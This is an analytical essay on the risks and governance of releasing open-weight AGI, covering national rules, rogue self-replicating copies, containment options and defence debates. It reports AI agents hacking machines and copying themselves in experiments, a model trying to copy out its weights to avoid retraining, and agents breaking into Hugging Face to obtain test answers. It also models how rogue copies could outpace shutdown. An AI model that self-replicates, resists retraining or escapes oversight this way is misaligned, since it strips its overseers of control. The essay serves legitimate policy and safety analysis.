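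Access tiers based on a model's abilities may not survive publication of its weights. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the general version of its M4 model and would offer them separately to approved research institutions in China. The restriction is likely to outlast publication only if MiniMax kept those abilities out of the weights, rather than just training the model to refuse.

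The Chinese government is also moving towards tiered rules for open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect it to allow free release of basic models, require a security review for frontier ones and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to an account linked to state television, the controls would cover transferring the underlying technology or running it on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model online. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing.

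China's proposal addresses irreversible release more directly than the US order of June, which restricted access to a hosted model. It also matters more for what the public can download, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Its effect depends on how strictly officials apply it, and they may be lenient because the government also sees open models as a way to compensate for its shortage of computing power. China also could not publish a model's weights for domestic use only, because one person could send the file abroad.

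### Legal powers in Europe and the United States

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model, and require the provider to reduce serious risks. Article 93 also allows it to ask a provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

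The Commission cannot fully "recall" a model that people have already downloaded. It could make Z.ai stop offering GLM-5.3 in Europe and warn its users, and could fine the company for breaking its duties. But Z.ai does not know who has copies and cannot delete them, and the Act gives the Commission no direct way to disable them.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also mostly do not cover people who remove safeguards. Under its 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Using the modified model in an attack may still be a crime, but police would have to find the person responsible. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers acknowledges that open-weight models are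 hard to monitor after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it concentrates on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

The US federal review of new frontier models is voluntary and reportedly exempts open-weight models from US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The government had not published the review framework by October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that its coverage was still unclear. If the exemption exists, the review mainly covers models that developers can still repair or withdraw after release, and omits US open-weight models, for which testing before release is the last chance to act.

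One argument for the exemption is that open models help small companies compete. Another is that a strict American review might only push users towards Chinese models. Some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, which more than 230 technology companies and organisations opposed in an open letter. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that this doesn't justify excusing open models from requirements to reduce risk. A duty to test models before publication would leave most of them available, and would apply while the developer could still decide not to release them.

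Such a duty might face a constitutional challenge if it let officials block publication. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends that any licensing system protect free speech even so. If courts ruled that weights are speech, the government would find it harder to stop a company from publishing them than from selling access to the same model.

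## Whether an AGI at large could sustain itself and be stopped

Laws, licences and cloud contracts work through people, so they are of little use against a copy of an AGI that runs without an operator. Most copies of a released AGI would probably have an operator, such as a criminal, a company or an enthusiast, who pays for the chips and sets the tasks. Investigators can look for that operator, police can make an arrest, and a cloud company can close the account. Stopping every operator who does harm would still be about as hard as stopping online crime, which no government has managed.

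Rogue copies are copies that no person controls. They would keep running after their operator lost interest, went to prison or lost control of them. Aguirre's claim that nobody could turn an AGI off is mainly about these copies. Someone could also create one on purpose. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "launch-and-detach" agent that pays its own running costs and that a developer might release for profit or as an open-ended experiment.

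### What a rogue copy needs

A rogue copy needs its weights, computing power, and usually money to pay for it. To last, a population of rogue copies must also replace its members at least as fast as people shut them down. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale, though this was a judgement about future systems rather than a measurement.

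A copy of a published model can download its own weights because they are public. A closed AGI would first have to copy its weights out of a guarded network, and the agents that left their test environments in 2026 are not known to have done this.

Larger models cost more to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that renting a chip that can run a small but capable model costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. A server for GLM-5.3 would cost about $17,500 a month at the price assumed earlier, and the servers for a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost about $158,000 a month. One installation can work on many tasks at once, so the income to pay for it need not come from a single job.

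Qu and colleagues express the financial condition as:

expected income ≥ cost of running the model + tools + servers and storage + payment fees + failed attempts

There is little evidence that present agents can earn enough to keep themselves running for long. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Some cheap models cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, so an agent with those earnings might narrowly cover its computing bill. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of real freelance projects, on which a leading agent completed only 2.5% to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and an AGI could by definition do most paid intellectual work.

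But if everyone had access to an AGI, everyone could sell the same work. Competition would push its price down towards the cost of running the model, leaving a rogue copy little to spend on new copies. The rogue copy would also lack the bank accounts, contracts and reputation of a legitimate business. It could avoid this competition through crime. Hackers already steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and a rogue copy that stole its computing power would not need to earn money to rent it. But the theft would give the victims a reason to look for the copy.

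### Tests of self-replication

The UK's AISI published RepliBench in 2025 to measure the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on another computer and keeping them running there. One task is to buy computing power from a simulated cloud company, and another is to pass a financial service's identity checks. The RepliBench paper reports that in 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of completing a task within ten attempts.

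AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and that two models passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and staying installed. Success rates on separate tasks also overstate a model's chance of completing the whole process. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four stages and could not retry, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI adds that the tasks are simplified, and that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world or would try to.

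*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether copies persisted and worked on different computers. It found significant obstacles, including the models' difficulty in keeping track of earlier information.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole process at once. They told an agent to break into a second computer and install a working model there, with the software it needs to act as an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The closed models could not reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

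| Model | Release | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Open weights | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Open weights | 33% | 27% |

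For a released model, the rate without refusals is more relevant, because somebody will remove the refusals. Opus 4 took full control of the target computer in every attempt but almost never got a copy running, so much of the progress in the following nine months came from models getting better at installing copies rather than at hacking.

Some copies went on to make further copies. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and installed itself in turn on machines in the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. Such chains are still unreliable. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, so without retries it would complete all three in about one run in a thousand.

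The targets were also much easier than real ones. Each had a single, simple weakness and no defences, and held a password that gave access to the whole machine. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and equipped that machine with suitable chips. They did not test whether an agent could find reachable, poorly protected machines with such chips on the internet, which they think would be the main bottleneck. No agent had to pay for its computing power or survive for weeks while people tried to remove it. The experiment is good evidence that current models can copy themselves onto an undefended machine, but almost no evidence about how long the copies would last.

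By late 2025, AISI had seen no model attempt this without instructions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that described plans to retrain it to obey harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without that training. The researchers had set up a situation likely to provoke such attempts. Whether a model would spread without instructions matters less with a released AGI, because a user can tell it to spread.

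*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says there is growing evidence of AI abilities that could undermine human control, but that present abilities are insufficient for a loss of control. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety rules no longer count self-replication among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

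### How a population of rogue copies would grow or shrink

A simple calculation can show which facts would decide whether rogue copies were uncontrollable. Its numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for any AI system. Suppose each copy obtains enough resources to start *b* new copies a month, while people shut down a share *d* of the existing ones. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the number after *t* months is:

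*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × (1 + *b* − *d*)^*t*

If each copy funds 0.2 new copies a month and people shut down 15% of existing copies each month, the population grows 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months. A thousand copies would become about 18,700 in five years. If people shut down 30% each month instead, the population shrinks 10% a month and halves in under seven months, and about two of the thousand copies would be left after five years.

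In the shrinking case, defenders miss 70% of the copies every month, yet the total still falls. "Uncontrollable" would then be the wrong word, even though nobody could find every copy. Qu and colleagues likewise say that such agents persist only if they start new copies faster than others take them down. But the weights would still be available after the last copy stopped, and anyone could use them to start more, so defenders would have to keep shutting copies down indefinitely.

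The speed of copying matters most. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If each rogue copy took over two new machines a month, the population would double every month even if defenders removed every copy present at the start of the month. To stop this growth, defenders would have to find copies within days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. Copies that must earn money to rent computing power would multiply much more slowly than copies that steal it, so the security of the world's AI servers may matter more than how much a rogue agent could earn honestly.

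The two rates would also change as the population grew. Easy targets and cheap chips would run out, and a larger population would attract more attention. In the growing case above, a fall in *b* from 0.2 to 0.15 would stop the growth. The eventual size matters as well as the early growth. A population that levelled off at 5,000 copies might be a lasting nuisance, like today's networks of hijacked computers, whereas one that levelled off at 50 million could rival the workforce of a large country.

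Cooperation among the copies could have the opposite effect. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population whose members work together to gain access to more computers. In each period, their joint attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), which rises with the number of copies. A success adds *κ* new copies for each existing one, and a fraction *μ* of the existing copies is lost whether or not the attempt succeeds. The population grows when:

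*κ* × *p*(*N*) > *μ*

This can create a threshold. Suppose *κ* is 0.5 and *μ* is 0.15, so the attempt must succeed more than 30% of the time for the population to grow. If a single copy succeeds 10% of the time, and each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by 3%, the threshold is about 300 copies. A population of 200 would shrink while one of 400 would grow, even though each copy is equally capable. The same pattern occurs in animals that survive better in groups.

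Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy, and it leaves out both the scarcity of computers and the fact that a large population is easier to notice. But it gives a good reason not to infer from a test of five agents that thousands would be safe. Crawley and Tanaka recommend enlarging populations gradually in controlled environments to look for a threshold. If there is one, defenders who act early have an advantage, because they only need to push the population below it.

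Shutdowns might also leave behind the copies that are hardest to find. These copies could evolve, but only if they were modified. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can reproduce with variations and adapt to narrow niches. Selection also lowered their mutation rates, and a language model can lower its own rate to zero, which may limit its evolution. Hintze thinks large models cannot yet feasibly reproduce by training their offspring, for both technical and economic reasons. An AGI could instead deliberately rewrite its own tools, although Qu and colleagues note that when current agents modify themselves, they often break something that worked.

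### Stopping rogue copies

Cloud companies would have to do much of the early work, since they can cut off a server within minutes of identifying it. They would also need to cooperate. If half of the copies run at companies that find and remove 50% of them a month, and the other half at companies that remove 5%, the overall removal rate starts at 27.5%. With 0.2 new copies a month for each existing one, the population shrinks at first. But if new copies stay with the same companies as the old ones, those at the less careful companies grow by 15% a month and soon make up nearly the whole population. A few careless or uncooperative providers could therefore undo the work of the rest, which makes this an international problem.

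Governments are poorly prepared to organise such a response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no agreement on the warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and recommends agreed criteria for detection, regular exercises, and better tracking of computing power.

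RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that simulated a meeting of senior US security officials during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's networks with no known motive. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need. A government that mistook rogue agents for a foreign attack might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

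If investigators could locate the copies, authorities could disconnect particular networks or cut the power to a data centre. These measures would disrupt legitimate work on the same machines, but the damage would be local. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if such measures were no longer enough. In its extreme scenario, the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, it poses an imminent catastrophic threat, and the United States must act alone and quickly.

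One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, data centres might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls can reduce the pulse tenfold. The pulses could wreck the electricity grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back.

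Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but would still do severe damage, since finance, public safety and industry all depend on it. One way would be to stop the main network operators from telling each other how to route traffic, but this would require control of companies in many countries at once. Another would be to disable the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. But stored copies of the addresses would keep much of the system working for about a day, and an AI might not need the names.

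Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but smaller routes would remain. None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to organise the rest of the response without the internet.

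The remaining option is to use other AI systems. One type would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, and another would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer considers such tools relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. The second type could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But it might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too.

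Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is essential. This strongly supports Aguirre's warning about an AGI that has already spread worldwide. It is much less informative about the earlier period, when there might be hundreds of rogue copies, because the paper deliberately leaves out local measures and those that countries would take together.

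### Dependence and entrenchment

In a scenario Aguirre sketches in AI Frontiers, released AGIs gain power largely in the open rather than mainly by hiding. They take on more and more work, including medicine, law and running companies, while people are still debating whether to allow it. They also produce most of the news and argue persuasively on their own behalf. Strange events follow, such as market disruptions and hacks with no obvious culprit, and the public calls for regulation. By then no human institution has enough power left to change course quickly.

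This scenario is a version of the gradual disempowerment argument, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in early 2025. They argued that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems fill most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no AI disobeys an order. Each replacement can also make sense for whoever makes it. For example, a company that keeps its human managers may lose to a competitor that replaces them with an AGI.

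Much of this could also happen with a closed AGI. Aguirre himself writes that even a largely controlled one would greatly speed up the replacement of people. Release mainly makes it harder to reverse. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its users at once, but each user of a published model would have to give it up separately, and anyone who did would be at a disadvantage against people who kept using it. But people with their own copies would depend less on a single company, and concentrated control of a closed AGI could also disempower them. As evidence, Aguirre cites the popularity of AI companions and predictions of job losses, but neither shows that institutions are losing the ability to change course.

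Those who doubt that rogue copies would become entrenched argue that chips are scarce, that the spending would be visible, and that the copies would face competing AIs under human control. The spending argument depends on how small an AGI can be. Ten thousand rogue copies, each on a server large enough for GLM-5.3, would cost $175 million a month, and somebody would probably notice that much unexplained spending. If each copy needed only one chip at $1,000 a month, the total would be $10 million a month spread over many suppliers, which could easily go unnoticed. The argument therefore weakens as computing gets cheaper and models get smaller.

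Controlled AIs would probably have far more computing power than rogue ones, at least at first, and could both search for them and compete with them for paid work. But unlike rogue copies, they would have to obey the law and wait for permission. Their advantage would also last only while people kept control of them, and the gradual disempowerment argument gives reason to doubt that people would.

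Scarce chips and visible spending are good reasons to expect that rogue copies would struggle if most people wanted them gone, but much weaker reasons to expect that people could withdraw an AGI they had come to rely on. The copies' owners would pay for chips openly, start new copies whenever it was profitable, and oppose any attempt to shut them down. In the population model, *b* would rise and *d* would fall without any copy having to escape or hide.

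## Whether defence can replace containment

Good security can delay the spread of an AGI's weights, but rivals would probably reproduce its abilities anyway. Many companies and security researchers conclude that society should focus on withstanding such systems, and that wide access to them would help.

### The case for wide access

In July 2026, US officials considered restricting Chinese open models after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft organised. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. Many of them sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open models, so they would lose business if governments restricted these models.

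Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly, whereas a closed one may fail in ways that only its developer could detect. Relying on a few closed models also gives a country single points of failure.

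The argument about outside research is well supported. Arditi and colleagues needed access to models' internal activity to find that refusal depends largely on one direction in that activity. An open model also stays available after its developer loses interest, so other scientists can repeat experiments on it. The letter's call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is weaker. That rule suits a hosted model, which a company can withdraw after the first incident. If the weights had been published, it would be too late to withhold them by the time harm was demonstrated.

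The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* and calls all attempts at control futile. Most rules apply in only one country, and most do not cover models that people run on their own computers. Withholding the best model may also achieve little, because a smaller one can sometimes match it with a better harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Schneier cites the Czech company Aisle, which used this approach to reproduce Mythos Preview's results in finding software flaws.

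However, finding flaws is easier than exploiting them. Schneier presents Kimi K3 as a rival to the best US models, but it did not take full control in any of the 41 browser tests that the British and American institutes ran that month. Schneier says any American lead is now only a few months, but even that helps if defenders use the time. A better argument for wide access is that newer models will attack software that older models wrote, so defenders will need to keep checking old programs with the best models available.

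### What a release adds to existing risk

Part of the disagreement is about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
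5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also made two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for this. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce and the victims had no good defence.

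The first assessment is out of date because open models can now build working attacks. It also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. The method is still useful, partly because it requires the same scrutiny of closed models, whose safeguards also fail. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much risk open models would add compared with closed ones.

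The estimate of how much risk a release adds depends on the starting point used for comparison. Suppose attackers with existing open models succeed 20% of the time and each new release adds two percentage points. Ten releases would double the success rate, but an analyst who updates the starting point after every release could approve all ten because each adds little.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

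In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists cause catastrophic harm but argues against trying to keep models capable of this from them indefinitely. That would require blocking a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough soil.

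Toner proposes treating the capability lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, for example, and plan how to recover from a large attack. How much this helps depends on how long the preparations take:

unprotected time = time needed to prepare − warning time

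With five months' warning, a three-month programme finishes in time, while an 18-month programme leaves society exposed for 13 months. Delaying the model's spread by another six months would shorten that gap to seven months. Containment is therefore useful even if it eventually fails. Toner supports limited delays for this reason, along with better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that preparation can start earlier.

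Toner does not promise that this will work. If progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances."

In Tse and colleagues' framework, the decision to publish a model depends partly on how prepared society is to absorb the harm, so the same model can be acceptable for one society and too dangerous for another. But published weights reach every country at once. A developer that waited until its own country was ready would still expose hospitals and power companies in countries that were not.

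### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after the letter's date, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's behalf. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control.

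Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He argued that open weights are irrelevant to this because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army and security ministry. His second concern is that people could use powerful models for hacking or biological attacks, or that the models themselves could have serious alignment problems. Open weights may increase these risks, since developers can't easily guard, monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

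Amodei called instead for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He also called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He said the tests should determine whether open models are riskier and whether methods such as modular training can reduce the risk. Testing would have to be global to be effective. Amodei thinks China might take part, because preventing biological attacks is in its interest too.

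Amodei read the letter as claiming that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejected both claims and thought the opposite at least as likely. The letter is more cautious than that, and says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic sells closed models, and mandatory tests would probably affect open ones more. A company whose hosted model failed a test could add filters and monitoring, but a developer of open weights would have to retrain the model or keep it private. Binding tests would therefore amount to a ban on publishing some models, though not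 on open weights in general. The letter opposes "premature restrictions", so the two sides mainly disagree about how much evidence of safety a developer should need before releasing weights it can't recall.

### Attack and defence in software

Software favours defenders in one important way, because whoever maintains a program can remove a flaw from every copy. But first somebody has to find and confirm the flaw, then write and distribute a patch, and users have to install it. An attacker has to find the flaw, write code that exploits it and reach one machine that still has it. AI has made finding flaws much faster for both sides, but has done less to speed up installation.

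Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, and together they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

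Progress was slower in free software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated serious and found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The true share may be higher, because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it.

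In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier called the data "fishy" and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic now publishes details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, notes that maintainers must work out whether a flaw is already known and whether attackers can reach the faulty component. The number of flaws a model finds therefore overstates how much safer it has made the software.

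A patch can also help attackers by revealing the flaw it fixes. GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox from fixes that users had not yet received. If every two weeks half of the machines still unpatched install the update, about 6% remain vulnerable after eight weeks, or 62,500 out of a million. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of their disclosure.

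Even so, attackers exploited fewer new flaws in the first half of 2026 than these figures might suggest. According to The Next Web, VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, about the same rate as for other flaws. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. These counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

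*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones, so open weights are only part of the cause. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head said in early November that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

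Software defence can improve quickly where a company controls its own code and updates. The organisations most at risk are those that were already slow to install patches, and access to a better model does not by itself make them faster.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face's defenders had trouble using the best models when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders got in by exploiting the way the site processes datasets, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped the company notice the intrusion. Staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions.

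Hugging Face's staff first sent the records to leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The records contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the attack, work out which credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

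Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. The case supports this for one kind of task, investigating an attack. The attackers were closed models with their safeguards switched off, so withholding GLM-5.2 from the public would not have prevented the attack and would have slowed the investigation.

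Hugging Face said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. Another remedy is to verify defenders in advance. Anthropic had announced a programme in May that lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. But such a programme helps only those who have already joined, and they must still send sensitive records to another company.

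The case also does not show that defenders need the most capable models to be open. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but could still analyse the records. A defender trying to find new flaws before an attacker does would have a greater need for the best model.

### Attack and defence in biology

A biological attacker has to obtain or design a pathogen, produce it and release it. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the pathogen, develop and test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to people. Amodei fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of these vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.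 That was exceptionally fast, and distribution took much longer.

An outbreak can grow enormously in that time. If it starts with 100 infected people and the total doubles every week, it passes 100 million in 20 weeks. If masks, testing and distancing slow the doubling to every three weeks, the total by then is about 10,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show why measures that work against many diseases matter. People can prepare them during the capability lag, whereas they can't make a specific vaccine for a virus that nobody has designed yet. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

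There is much less evidence about AI in biology than in software. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 industry report that several leading laboratories had added restrictions because they could not rule out their models helping novices develop chemical or biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models would help. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models were not significantly better than the internet for finding relevant information. They added that information may not be the main obstacle, and an attacker would also need materials and practical skill.

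Models have improved greatly since 2024, and a mistake in biology could kill millions before a vaccine was ready. The case for withholding dangerous abilities is therefore stronger here than in software, even though the evidence is weaker. Containment may also be more practical, because developers have had more success keeping biological knowledge out of models than keeping out hacking skill.

### Concentration of power

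Keeping an AGI closed leaves its owner in control of it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, while other people can change an open model. That control matters more as people rely more on AI for information and public services. The suspension of Fable 5 showed how quickly a government and one company could take a model away from everyone.

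Enforcing containment could concentrate power further. As dangerous models became cheaper to train and run, the authorities would have to watch more people. Toner notes that some people concerned with AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to technological risks. Citizens would find it very hard to resist a government that had both that surveillance and an AGI.

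These are strong objections to permanent containment by a few companies or states, but publishing an AGI would only partly solve the problem, because power would still depend on computing capacity. A state that ran a million copies could do far more than a newspaper or opposition party that ran ten. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open models are unlikely to make the chip and computing markets less concentrated. An authoritarian government could also download the weights and use them for surveillance.

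Many people can use an AGI without its weights being public. Several competing companies could host AGIs under independent inspection, which would spread power somewhat and still let a developer withdraw a faulty system. Aguirre's proposal not to build AGI yet would leave nobody with a monopoly on AGI, but some authority would have to enforce the proposal against companies and states that wanted an AGI.

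### When both sides have an AGI

If everybody had the same AGI, defenders would still have some advantages in software. They can examine their own systems more fully than an outsider can, and they can fix a program before releasing it. An AGI that searched a program as thoroughly as any attacker would should find most of the same flaws. But defenders need to deal with every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. If a network has *n* weak points and an attacker has an independent chance *q* of getting through each, then:

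chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a system has 1,000 weak points and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting through each one, the chance of a breach is about 63%. If the defender's AGI cuts the chance at each point to 0.01%, the chance of a breach falls to about 10%. But if the attacker's AGI also finds ten times as many weak points, it returns to 63%. Two equal AGIs could therefore leave the defender as exposed as before. Defenders as a group would have more computing power than most criminals, but a small hospital might not.

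In biology, an AGI might design a vaccine in hours, but people would still have to test, produce and deliver it. An attacker would also face physical delays, since growing a pathogen takes time, but could finish that work before anyone knew there was a threat. Defenders could therefore have less time than the attacker, even with an equally capable AGI.

Defences against hackers would also help against an AGI that served neither side. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and Hugging Face could detect and remove them without knowing why they were there. Schneier calls the agents' behaviour "genie behavior", in which a system does what someone asked in a way they did not want. Better instructions would prevent particular cases, but Schneier argues that people can never specify a goal completely.

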